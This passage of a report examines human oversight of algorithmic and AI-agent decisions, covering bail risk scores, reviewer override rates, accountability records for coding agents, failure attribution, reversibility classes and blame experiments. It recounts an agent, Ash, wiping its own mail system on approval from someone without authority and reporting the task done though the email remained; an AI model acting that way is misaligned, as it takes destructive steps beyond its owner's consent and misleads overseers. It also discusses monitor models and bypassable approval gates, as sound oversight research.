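The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues gives the counts behind these results. Judges departed from the recommendation in 284 of 943 cases (30 percent) when they could not see it, and in 232 of 948 (24 percent) when they could. Most of the disagreement in the second group would therefore have existed without the advice, and seeing the score brought roughly 6 more cases in 100 into line with it. A separate analysis in the preprint found that judges did not reliably override the recommendation in the right cases.

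Judges in Utah were much harsher than the same assessment recommended, whereas judges in Wisconsin tended to be more lenient than it recommended. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from a trial in four Utah counties, where judges decide from paperwork without a hearing. When the assessment favoured release without bail, judges demanded cash about 80 percent of the time if they had not seen it and 72 percent if they had.

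In their overrides, the Utah judges had noticed something about risk that the score missed. Where the assessment favoured release and judges had not seen it, 9.8 percent of the people they released were rearrested within two years, against 14 percent of those from whom they demanded bail. That doesn't make the overrides correct, since 86 percent of the people asked for bail were not rearrested, and many of them might have behaved without it. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score estimates what someone will do if released but not whether bail would change it. They propose scores that weigh the outcomes with and without bail.

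Findings from one court therefore don't carry over to the next. In a policy brief, Walter (2023) cites research by Stevenson and Doleac showing that if judges had followed the algorithm, fewer people would have gone to prison with no loss of public safety. In Wisconsin, by contrast, following the algorithm would have led to more needless bail. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* reports that American judges frequently ignore such recommendations, so the tools have done little to reduce bail and detention. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and found at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

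### Averages across hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, because a single trial can be unusual. Every experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. To compare different tasks, they divided each difference in performance by how much individual results varied. On this scale, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

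People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23. The loss was slightly larger for decisions, at 0.27, while for tasks such as writing the combination may have done a little better than either alone. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output, which is the arrangement most oversight rules are written for.

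The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate program for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | Program alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 percent right | 73 percent | 69 percent |
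| Identifying birds | 81 percent right | 73 percent | 90 percent |

They suggest this happens because people who are good at a task can also tell when the program is wrong. Someone who can barely recognise a fake review has no good basis for overruling the program.

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, including language-model assistants. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination trailed the better of the two by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each step, so some entries may be wrong, but the pattern matches the earlier analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies. Because peer review takes time, these experiments also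 tested older models than people now use. If AI keeps improving at decisions, more decisions will resemble the hotel-review task than the bird task.

Which of these comparisons matters depends on the choice an organisation faces. If the law requires a judge to pass sentence, the useful question is whether software improves her decisions, and on average it does improve people's decisions. If an agency could automate a decision and wants to add a reviewer as a safeguard, it should compare the reviewer and software together with the software alone. On average, adding a reviewer makes decisions less accurate, at least when the reviewer has only the information the software used.

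Part of the reason is automation bias, which affects experts as well as lay people, according to evidence Ben Green (2021) reviews in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Police in London, for example, judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 percent of people let a partly automated car drive into an object on the road. It also reports that two academics at the Wharton business school coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's judgement as one's own.

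But the professionals in the Commission's experiment relied too little on the software and ignored advice that would have earned them money. People rely on software too much in some settings and too little in others, and in both they are bad at telling its good recommendations from its bad ones.

### How often officials change the result

Outside the laboratory, the usual evidence is how often reviewers override the software. In 2014 Poland introduced a system that scored unemployed people on 24 pieces of information and put each person into one of three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. People in the third group, about 30 percent of the total, got little. Clerks could change the result, but early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 case in 100. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, most lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble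 with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In some offices the software in effect decided, while in others staff treated it as one part of a wider assessment. After criticism from auditors and a defeat in the Constitutional Court, the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. The score determines how much protection she gets, and officers may raise it if they think she is in more danger. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic score in 95 percent of cases. Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure, and officials repeated it to the New York Times a decade after the study.

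A wrong low score can have irreversible consequences. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a republished New York Times article, reports that at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after VioGén assessed them. In the 98 killings that judges reviewed, the system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. The review covered only women who were killed, so it can't show how often a low score is wrong. Spain's interior ministry comes closer to measuring this, with figures showing that about 8 percent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 percent of those at low risk have reported further harm.

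Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, which affects decisions on leave and parole. About 100 staff, called validators, confirm or change its result. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that validators agree with the tool in at least 95 percent of cases, according to the head of the prison rehabilitation service.

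| Decision | Period | How often people departed from the software | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for unemployed people, Poland | Early years of the 2014–2019 scheme | Just under 1 in 100 | AlgorithmWatch |
| Protection from domestic violence, Spain | 2014, and again in 2024 | About 5 in 100 | AlgorithmWatch, The Star |
| Prison leave and parole, Catalonia | Eleven years after the launch | 5 in 100 or fewer | AlgorithmWatch |
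| Bail in Dane County, Wisconsin, score shown | 2017–2019 | 24 in 100 | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
| Bail in four Utah counties, score shown | Trial reported in 2026 | 52 in 100 | Imai and colleagues |

Judges may differ from clerks because they are used to deciding for themselves and are hard to discipline for it. They would also have to make their decisions even if there were no software, whereas a Polish clerk's main task was to enter the answers.

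Reviewers can agree with software at a high rate because they barely examine the cases. According to company documents that ProPublica published in 2023, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, after software had marked them as not matching the patient's diagnosis. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, which is too short to open a patient's file. Cigna said that the process sped up payments for routine tests and did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment.

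Another insurer, UnitedHealth, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. If staff can lose their jobs for departing from a prediction, their agreement reflects how well management enforces the target and is not evidence that the prediction is accurate. Families sued in November 2023, alleging that more than 90 percent of appealed coverage refusals were reversed. That figure can't be applied to all refusals, because very few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides its staff and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge let the families' contract claims go ahead.

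### Telling a good tool from a passive reviewer

Without data on how long reviews took or a leaked internal target, auditors have to look at which cases reviewers overrode to find out whether a low override rate comes from good software or passive reviewers.

Two hypothetical loan offices each handle 1,000 refusals recommended by software. Officers in each office override 50 of them, or 5 percent. Auditors then reread every file without seeing the software's recommendation or the officer's decision.

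| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that were wrong | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong ones the officers overrode | 32 | 10 |
| Right ones the officers overrode | 18 | 40 |
| Share of wrong recommendations caught | 80 percent | 5 percent |
| Mistakes left after review | 26 | 230 |

In Office A the software is good, and the officers catch most of its errors. In Office B the officers override 5 percent of the wrong recommendations and 5 percent of the right ones, as they would if they picked files at random, and they leave more mistakes than the software alone.

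Auditors can tell the offices apart by re-reading a random sample. In 200 refusals that officers had accepted, they would expect to find about 2 mistakes in Office A and 40 in Office B. The bank in the loan example already re-reads 200 refusals a month to decide whether to suspend its score. If it also recorded which of them an officer had reviewed, it could use the same re-reading to evaluate the officers. A manager can also slip a few files with known errors into the officers' work and count how many they correct.

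Nobody has published such a test, so the records from Spain, Catalonia and Poland can't settle the matter. The Catalan figures show why one is needed. Official figures from 2014 indicate that RisCanvi flagged 77 percent of the inmates who went on to reoffend and cleared 57 percent of those who didn't. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82 percent of its warnings were wrong. All three figures can be true because few inmates reoffended. If 110 out of 1,000 inmates reoffend, the tool correctly flags 85 of them and wrongly flags 383 of the other 890, so 383 of its 468 warnings are wrong.

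Validators who accept 95 percent of the results must therefore be accepting many false alarms. But Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the tool, finds it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. If he is right, validators who changed the result more often might keep more people in prison without predicting any better.

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a faulty score comes from child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When deciding whether to investigate, they use a program's estimate, based on official records, of how likely a child is to be removed from home. A technical fault made the program show some wrong scores. In a 2020 study that Green cites, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The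 screeners also had the caller's account and the family's records, whereas the professionals in the Commission's experiment had no comparable information.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green thinks requirements for human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that none of these approaches has good evidence behind it. Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid with a token reviewer, officials tend to use their discretion in the wrong cases, and nobody has defined "meaningful" in a way that improves outcomes.

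Green's more original point is that such rules make flawed tools acceptable. A government can promote an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then answer complaints about its errors by saying that staff have the final word. Austria's employment service praised its scoring system for precision but told critics it was only a second opinion. Green finds the same contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling on sentencing. If a risk score is not allowed to change any sentence, judges have no reason to see it, and if it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough for that.

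Oversight rules also direct blame at whoever is nearest the final decision. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the companies behind the system blamed its users. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use such a system should answer for the arrest. In this report's terms, a rule about the final decision point had drawn attention away from the decision to buy the system.

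Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that any planned human review works, and to wait for public approval. Green also says they should not use an untrustworthy tool, even with a reviewer. *El Estado algorítmico*, an article on VioGén and RisCanvi, likewise concludes that the AI Act's oversight duty is ineffective in practice, but it relies on legal and official documents rather than tests. It calls instead for a "reserve of humanity" in public decisions.

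The argument is convincing against rules that merely assume review works, but less convincing as a reason to do without reviewers. Most of Green's evidence concerns how accurately people predict, often in experiments where they knew no more than the software. It applies less to an official who can phone a claimant and learn that her payslips belong to someone else. Accuracy is also only one reason to involve a person. A defendant still has a claim to a judge who will answer for his sentence, even if a program predicts reoffending slightly better, although this requires that the judge really decides. Green's own remedy includes human review where an agency can show that it helps.

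### Making a reviewer useful

Time is the most obvious requirement and the most expensive. An officer who gives each file 20 minutes instead of 96 seconds reads 24 a day instead of 300, so the bank needs a dozen more officers. The bank could spend less by giving officers only the files near the threshold, a random sample of the rest, and every appeal. The van owner's file, which scored 574 against a threshold of 600, would probably get a proper reading. Someone with a worse mix-up and a score of 400 would get one only if their file was sampled or they appealed.

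Training helps only up to a point. Green cites research showing that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine. The Financial Times column describes how airlines go further, teaching pilots how each automated mode can fail and encouraging them to fly by hand occasionally to keep their skills. A loan officer could similarly judge a few files a week without a score.

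Evidence is mixed on whether explaining the software's reasoning helps reviewers. Walter describes an experiment in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people spot the bias. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI when it came with explanations. But Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. These findings are compatible, because an explanation that makes people follow a mostly correct program will raise their average accuracy while making the program's errors harder to catch.

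Reviewers also need the authority to disagree without fear or extra work. Polish clerks had the right to change a profile but were afraid to use it. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's signature for every override but nothing for an acceptance, which makes agreeing easier. Asking for a sentence of reasons in both cases would remove that imbalance. But reviewers who override freely also need checking, as with the judges in Utah, who had full authority to disagree.

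Several experiments suggest that people use software better if they write down their own judgement before seeing its answer. Suppose the score is wrong about 10 files in 100 and an officer reading alone is wrong about 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree about 26 files and are both wrong about 2. If a second officer re-reads those 26 files and gets 85 percent of them right, about 4 mistakes remain among them, for a total of about 6, compared with 10 for the score alone. The gain disappears if the first officer sees the score beforehand and just agrees with it. It also shrinks if both make the same mistake because of a bad record, as they would in the van owner's case unless the officer checks whose debts she is looking at.

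Software can add up the debts, so the officer's time is better spent confirming that they belong to the applicant than giving a second opinion on creditworthiness. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though the comparison can't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

Reviewers check more carefully when they expect to be questioned. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors if they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accuracy is hard to judge when nobody learns the right answer. If a prisoner never gets parole, for example, nobody finds out what he would have done after release. In such cases a reviewer can instead account for which records she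 opened, what she thought before she saw the score, and why she accepted it. Her manager has to answer for the caseload and the targets, because a reviewer with 1.2 seconds for each file has no time to take these steps.

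## Measurements of AI agents: tracing responsibility and undoing actions

A loan officer with enough time can check one score against one file, but an AI agent gives her far more to check. An agent is a program built around a language model that plans a task and carries it out over many steps, using tools such as email, databases and web browsers. A bank could give an agent the van owner's whole application. The agent would collect her statements, look up her credit record, copy figures into her file, request the score, write the refusal and send it, perhaps without anyone checking its work until she complained.

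At each of those steps an officer might once have noticed something wrong. Mistakes are also harder to find afterwards. An ordinary program usually stops with an error message where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can fail silently, and that the effects of a bad early decision may appear only many steps later. If the agent attaches another person's debts to the file at step 4, the letter may go out at step 30. Someone then has to trace the error back to step 4, work out who answers for it, and undo what followed.

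### An agent that wiped its own mail system

Early in 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying out agents that had their own email accounts and wide control over the virtual computers they ran on. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to Ash, an agent belonging to a researcher called Chris.

A colleague, Natalie, emailed Ash a made-up password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a message. After some searching, it offered to reset the whole email account instead. Natalie agreed, Ash asked her to confirm, and she agreed again. Ash then wiped the working mail setup on its own computer and reported that the job was done. But Chris found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's server, and had to reinstall the mail setup by hand.

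Nobody formally answered for this, and Shapira and colleagues leave open who should have. It was a laboratory test, and the only harm was some lost time. A person was in the loop, because Ash waited for two confirmations before the destructive step, but they came from someone with no authority over the account. Chris had given the agent the power to wipe its mail and could have limited who could approve that, so he seems the right person to explain the loss. The companies that supplied the model and the agent software might also have to explain why neither product required the owner's consent.

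### A duty to check, and no record of checking

Programmers use agents heavily and software projects keep detailed logs, so software development is a good place to test whether people can trace who was responsible for what. A programmer or an agent usually proposes a change as a *pull request*, which others can review before someone merges it into the shared code.

In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) collected 121 documents about four coding tools: GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The documents include product manuals, descriptions of the code-hosting platform's controls, and eighteen policy documents from seven providers. Farrag and Saber used them to build an Accountability Event Map, which follows a code change through nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running automatic checks,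 review, approval, merging and deployment. The map includes up to five questions for each event.

| Dimension | Question | An answer from the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may do this? | GitHub's agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request |
| Execution | Who did it, and under whose name? | GitHub lists the agent as author and the human as co-author, while Claude Code posts replies to reviewers from the human's account |
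| Verification | Who must check, and does work stop until they do? | Fifteen of eighteen mechanisms stop the work, but users can switch off or bypass thirteen of those |
| Consequence | Who bears the result under the terms? | The user, in nearly all the terms that address it |
| Record | What trace remains? | That an action took place, but not that anyone checked it |

Farrag and Saber first sorted the checks on a single scale, from compulsory to advised. They abandoned the scale because of a Cursor product that rates a pull request's risk and approves it if the rating is below a limit set by the user. This check is compulsory, because work stops until it happens, but no person makes it. Baum and Laux's gate also has two separate parts, the compulsory check and the person who makes it, since a gate can exist without a person.

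Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating any suggestion they use. Farrag and Saber say that, on an ordinary reading of the contract, users keep that duty even when Cursor's own software does the evaluating. But nothing in the documents suggests that the software's approval would look different from one a person had thought about. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that customers could let its review software approve changes too, with the option off by default.

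The documents name no record, for any of the 36 combinations of tool and event, that would show the user did the checks the terms require. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether the review endorsed the change or only commented on it. The entry expires after 180 days. Farrag and Saber conclude that if a merged change caused an accident seven months later, the published records could not show who had endorsed it or why.

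This finding is weaker than it may sound because it covers what companies have published, not what programmers do. Claims that something is missing are also easy to get wrong. Farrag and Saber made eight such claims about particular tools, and other readers refuted five by searching the same pages more thoroughly. The broader claim about records held up when another reader checked the tools' manuals. It also fits a study they cite, in which researchers inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand and found no visible reason for a third of the rejections.

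The gap existed before agents, since an approval has never shown whether the reviewer read the code. With agents, there may no longer be anyone involved who could have judged the change. A log could at least distinguish approvals from comments and people from programs, as Farrag and Saber recommend. They also report the objection that reviewers would soon complete any compulsory record of checking as a formality.

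### Finding the step that went wrong

When several agents fail at a shared task, somebody has to find the mistake in a log that may run to more than a hundred steps. In 2025 Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released Who&When, a benchmark for this with failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. In each log, experts marked the agent and step responsible for the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) reports that the best results at the time were 53.5 percent for naming the right agent and 14.2 percent for naming the right step.

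Newer methods are much better at tracing failures. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first work out which earlier steps each step drew information from. They then trace the failure backwards and ask a language model which correction would have prevented it. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also map how an error spreads, and they summarise distant parts of a long log so that the model can read one part closely and still have the context of the rest.

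| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best in 2025 | 53.5 percent | 14.2 percent |
| Who&When, logs from a hand-built system | Liao and colleagues | 74.1 percent | 32.8 percent |
| Who&When, logs from automatically built systems | Liao and colleagues | 66.7 percent | 50.0 percent |
| Who&When, all logs | Deng and colleagues | 72.3 percent | 52.7 percent |
| Who&When Pro, a sample of text logs | Deng and colleagues | 85.4 percent | 80.3 percent |

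The higher score in the last row comes from an easier test. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs up to a chosen point and inserted an error there, producing 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. When Deng and colleagues showed a model the whole log and asked for the decisive step, it was right about 70 percent of the time on their sample from the new benchmark and at most 18 percent of the time on the old one. A planted error probably stands out more than one that arises naturally. On natural failures, the best method still picks the wrong step nearly half the time. This is accurate enough to help an engineer decide where to look first, but not to settle who should answer for the failure.

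The definition of a decisive error also has a gap. It uses the same simple test of a cause, so if two agents each make a mistake that would be enough on its own to cause a refusal, neither mistake counts as decisive.

Most of these methods infer from the log alone what a correction would have done. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that nobody can tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside it by reading a finished log. In their example from a collection of safety tests, about 85 percent of the runs that ended in unsafe actions involved the same kind of tool response, which therefore seemed to be the cause, but the designers had built about 85 percent of the classified tests around that kind of response.

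Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to restore the system to a saved point, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue. They found that a restored system can behave differently from the original. They saved 24 situations, restored each one five times, and continued it with a fixed script. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 situations when simulated tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when the tools failed 20 percent of the time. Comparing the copies only with each other would therefore have missed the errors. The saved copies lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that as well, every copy matched the original.

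Exact replay may also be impossible when the agent runs on a model hosted by another company. The investigator would then have to run both versions many times and compare how often each fails. Even a perfect method would identify only a program, so a forum would still need an accountability map to find the person who deployed that agent and set its limits.

### Auditors that repeat accusations

When a fault crosses company boundaries, an investigator may have no shared log, only the report that each company's agent filed. Arslan tested how well an AI auditor could trace a fault from such reports. Six agents each handled one link of a supply chain, from certifying raw material to receiving goods in a shop. Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five links, or at none. Each agent could raise an alarm and say where it thought the problem had started. A different model, acting as the auditor,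 then read the reports and named the source.

In 95 percent of runs, the auditor named a link that at least one agent had already suggested. This worked well when one of the suggestions was right. In one set of runs, no agent had suggested the true source in 59.5 percent of cases. The auditor found it in only 4.1 percent of those cases, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing among the five links. When given the original documents from those runs instead of the reports, the auditor found the source in 60.3 percent of the same cases.

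To find out why, Arslan edited the reports, deleting the clause that gave the agent's suspected source and keeping every observation. Accuracy rose from 4.1 to 45.2 percent in the difficult cases, where every suggestion was wrong, but fell from 70.5 to 55.7 percent where the agents had been right. Deleting the clause therefore improves overall accuracy only if every suggestion is wrong in more than about 26 percent of cases. For a second set of agents, the threshold was about 25 percent.

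Arslan also tested the auditor on runs with no fault. It correctly accused nobody in the 7,996 runs where every agent stayed silent. But when an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4 percent of runs with one set of agents and 62.6 percent with the other. A company could therefore get a rival blamed by filing a confident accusation.

The simulations were artificial, and Arslan ran the deletion test only after the study's main hypothesis, about how agents share responsibility for raising alarms, had failed. But the benefit of deletion reappeared in a simulated software project, and also with two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, whose accuracy in the difficult cases rose by 8.5 to 39 percentage points. The harm from deletion disappeared in the software project, apparently because the evidence was good enough without the suggestions. Arslan proposes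 keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that an auditor can work without the conclusions. An ombudsman could try the same with the reports of the bank and the scoring company, although the experiment included no human auditors.

### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) sorts an AI agent's possible actions by how far someone could undo them. It applies this scheme to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software.

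| Class | What it means | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state can come back exactly | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
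| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone | 115 |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
2. Whoever acted can put that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

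Ash's reset fails the second condition, because Chris had to rebuild the mail system himself, so it belongs in R3 at best.

Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that change something, more than half are in R4. These figures count tools, not how often agents use them, and the classes are draft judgements that AI helped to write. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were more cautious and 6 were less cautious.

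The ratings differ mainly because the conditions leave room for interpretation. For example, changing a shared document may send a colleague a notification, which could count as someone outside seeing the change. Under the written rules, reviewers should ignore incidental notifications and look at whether the document can be restored, but a reviewer who counts every possible notification will choose a higher class. Sufi and the draft also made different assumptions about who could carry out a recovery and whether to allow for things going wrong. The sample made agreement less likely because it included every tool in R1 and R2, the classes that depend most on such assumptions. Some AI suggestions were also mistaken, and Sufi approved 139 of the ratings in batches from AI proposals. The result shows that two people could apply the scheme to the same tool and give an agent different freedoms,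 but not that half the labels are wrong.

The classes also measure whether an action can be undone, not how much harm it does. Even a trivial message to an outsider is R4, because the outsider has read it. The van owner's refusal letter would be R4 even if the bank approved her loan the next morning and left her no worse off. A compensable action could still do serious damage before the compensation arrives. Waghmare and Sufi say that the classes don't replace a judgement of severity.

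### When undoing erases someone else's work

Even with a saved copy, it may not be possible to undo a mistake if other people have since worked on the file. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a text file, let a second writer change it, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The results were the same for all four versions of the file they used.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Remove only the agent's edit |
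|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the file | Works | Works | Works |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to sort out | Works, and keeps the colleague's work |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to sort out | Leaves the file for a person to sort out |

Suppose the loan agent changes the van owner's file on Monday. On Tuesday she proves that the debts aren't hers, and a clerk removes them. On Wednesday the bank discovers the agent's mistake and restores Sunday's backup, which erases both the agent's error and the clerk's correction.

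Undoing can even remove the wrong change. Programmers commonly store their work in Git, which keeps a history of saved changes, and a standard way to undo a mistake is to step back by one saved change. In the tests, a colleague had saved a change after the agent did, so stepping back removed the colleague's change from the history and left the agent's in place. In a database test, the agent had created a table and someone else had added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted that row, but it returned the database to exactly its earlier state, so a before-and-after comparison would have shown a perfect recovery.

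A simple check prevented this damage. If anything had changed since the agent acted, the software stopped and left the decision to a person. Waghmare and Sufi tested only changes made one after another, so the check might still fail if two people wrote at the same moment. Other recoveries depended on details too specific for any general label. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab, an unsaved draft in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

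The loan map gives a way to undo each decision. These tests suggest that whoever answers for a decision should also try that method on a file that somebody has changed after the decision was made.

### Approving less and undoing more

The obvious way to control an agent is to have it ask a person before it changes anything. Waghmare and Sufi calculated that this would have produced 1,895 requests, or about 1.6 a run, in 1,209 ordinary runs that other researchers had recorded. An office that gave agents 200 such tasks a day would receive about 315 requests. Darapaneni and colleagues' hypothetical reviewer, who had 96 seconds for each decision, faced roughly the same load.

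People who approve hundreds of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, are likely to stop reading them. Automation bias makes this approval fatigue worse. Waghmare and Sufi counted the requests but didn't study how people respond to them. Farrag and Saber point out that GitHub's approval button, which lets automatic checks run on an agent's code, requires a click but doesn't verify that the person has read anything. GitHub's manual calls the permission prompt a key safety mechanism but also describes a mode in which users can turn it off.

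Singapore's framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, requires people to approve an agent's work only at checkpoints where a choice is critical or irreversible, according to an opinion piece on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no. Between checkpoints, technical limits confine each agent to a defined task and area, and other agents monitor it and raise an alarm if it goes outside them. Farrag and Saber note that the framework also makes human accountability one of its four pillars.

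In the automatic mode of Claude Code, a coding tool, a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. By default, it blocks changes to live systems and merges of pull requests that no human has approved. These actions go ahead only if a person approves them, so people make the decision in cases where a mistake would be hardest to repair. This safeguard relies on the second model to recognize those cases, so someone at the provider and someone at the deployer should answer for how often it misses one.

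Checkpoints depend on the list of irreversible steps, and the disagreement over the 148 tools suggests that organisations would draw up different lists. Small steps can also add up. If an agent wrongly marks one application for refusal, a clerk can reverse the mistake in a minute, but if it marks 400 overnight and the letters go out the next morning, no single step may have looked critical. A limit on how many files an agent may change before a person reviews them would deal with this better than a checkpoint on each file. The framework also has to specify who may approve an action, because Ash did stop at a checkpoint of sorts, but the wrong person gave approval.

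An organisation can change the steps so that fewer are irreversible, instead of asking more often. The classes for the loan agent might be as follows.

| Step | Class now | Change to the process | Class afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read her bank statements | R0 | None | R0 |
| Replace the income figure in her file | R4 if nobody keeps the old one | Keep every version | R1 |
| Send the refusal letter | R4 | Hold it for a day | R1 until it goes out |
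| Tell a credit bureau about the refusal | R4 | Wait until the time for an appeal has passed | R1 until then |

An officer could then make one careful decision before the letter is sent, with the whole file in front of her. As with the option value of waiting, the delay is worth the lost time only if she or someone else uses it to learn more, in this case by checking the file.

There is little evidence so far that making actions reversible reduces approval requests. When Waghmare and Sufi assumed that a saved copy existed wherever their conditions allowed one, the number of requests in the ordinary runs fell by one, from 1,904 to 1,903, under the version of their rules they tested. Very few of the recorded actions were edits to private files, which are the easiest to restore. Most of any reduction would have to come from redesigning tools, for example by giving an email program a queue that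 holds messages before sending them.

Queues and backups don't help when the harm is immediate, as when an agent changes the dose on a patient's pump. A person must still approve such actions, and that approval is more reliable if the person hasn't already clicked through hundreds of requests about files that are easy to restore.

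## Experiments and surveys on blame and on reserved decisions

A person who must approve an agent's riskier actions may also take the blame when one goes wrong. How much depends on the people who judge her, such as jurors, managers and newspaper readers. Economists and psychologists have run experiments on how people divide blame, and pollsters have asked the public which decisions should stay with humans.

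### Handing over an unfair choice

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether people can escape punishment by letting someone else make an unfair choice. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with a leader, a deputy and two receivers. The leader could split 20 points, worth three Swiss francs each, fairly, with five for each player, or unfairly, with nine each for himself and the deputy and one for each receiver. He could also let the deputy choose. Afterwards, a receiver could give up one point to take up to seven points from the others.

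| Who chose the unfair split | Average points taken from the leader | Average points taken from the deputy |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The deputy, after the leader handed over the choice | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after the leader handed over the choice | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Handing over the choice cut the leader's punishment by more than two-thirds, although he could have guaranteed a fair split himself. The share of leaders who handed it over was 17 percent when receivers could not punish and 56 percent when they could. Leaders who handed over the choice also earned the most, averaging 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for splitting fairly and 4.73 for splitting unfairly. In a ten-round version, receivers didn't change how they punished, and leaders handed over the choice more often in the later rounds.

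The die was tested in a separate session, where leaders who personally chose the unfair split lost 4.64 points. A leader who used the die therefore escaped some punishment, but less than one who used a deputy. Software is like the die because nobody can take points from it. If people treat the two alike, a bank that lets software refuse loans will escape less blame than one that leaves refusals to its loan officers. The bank then has a reason to keep an officer in the process even if she adds nothing to the decision.

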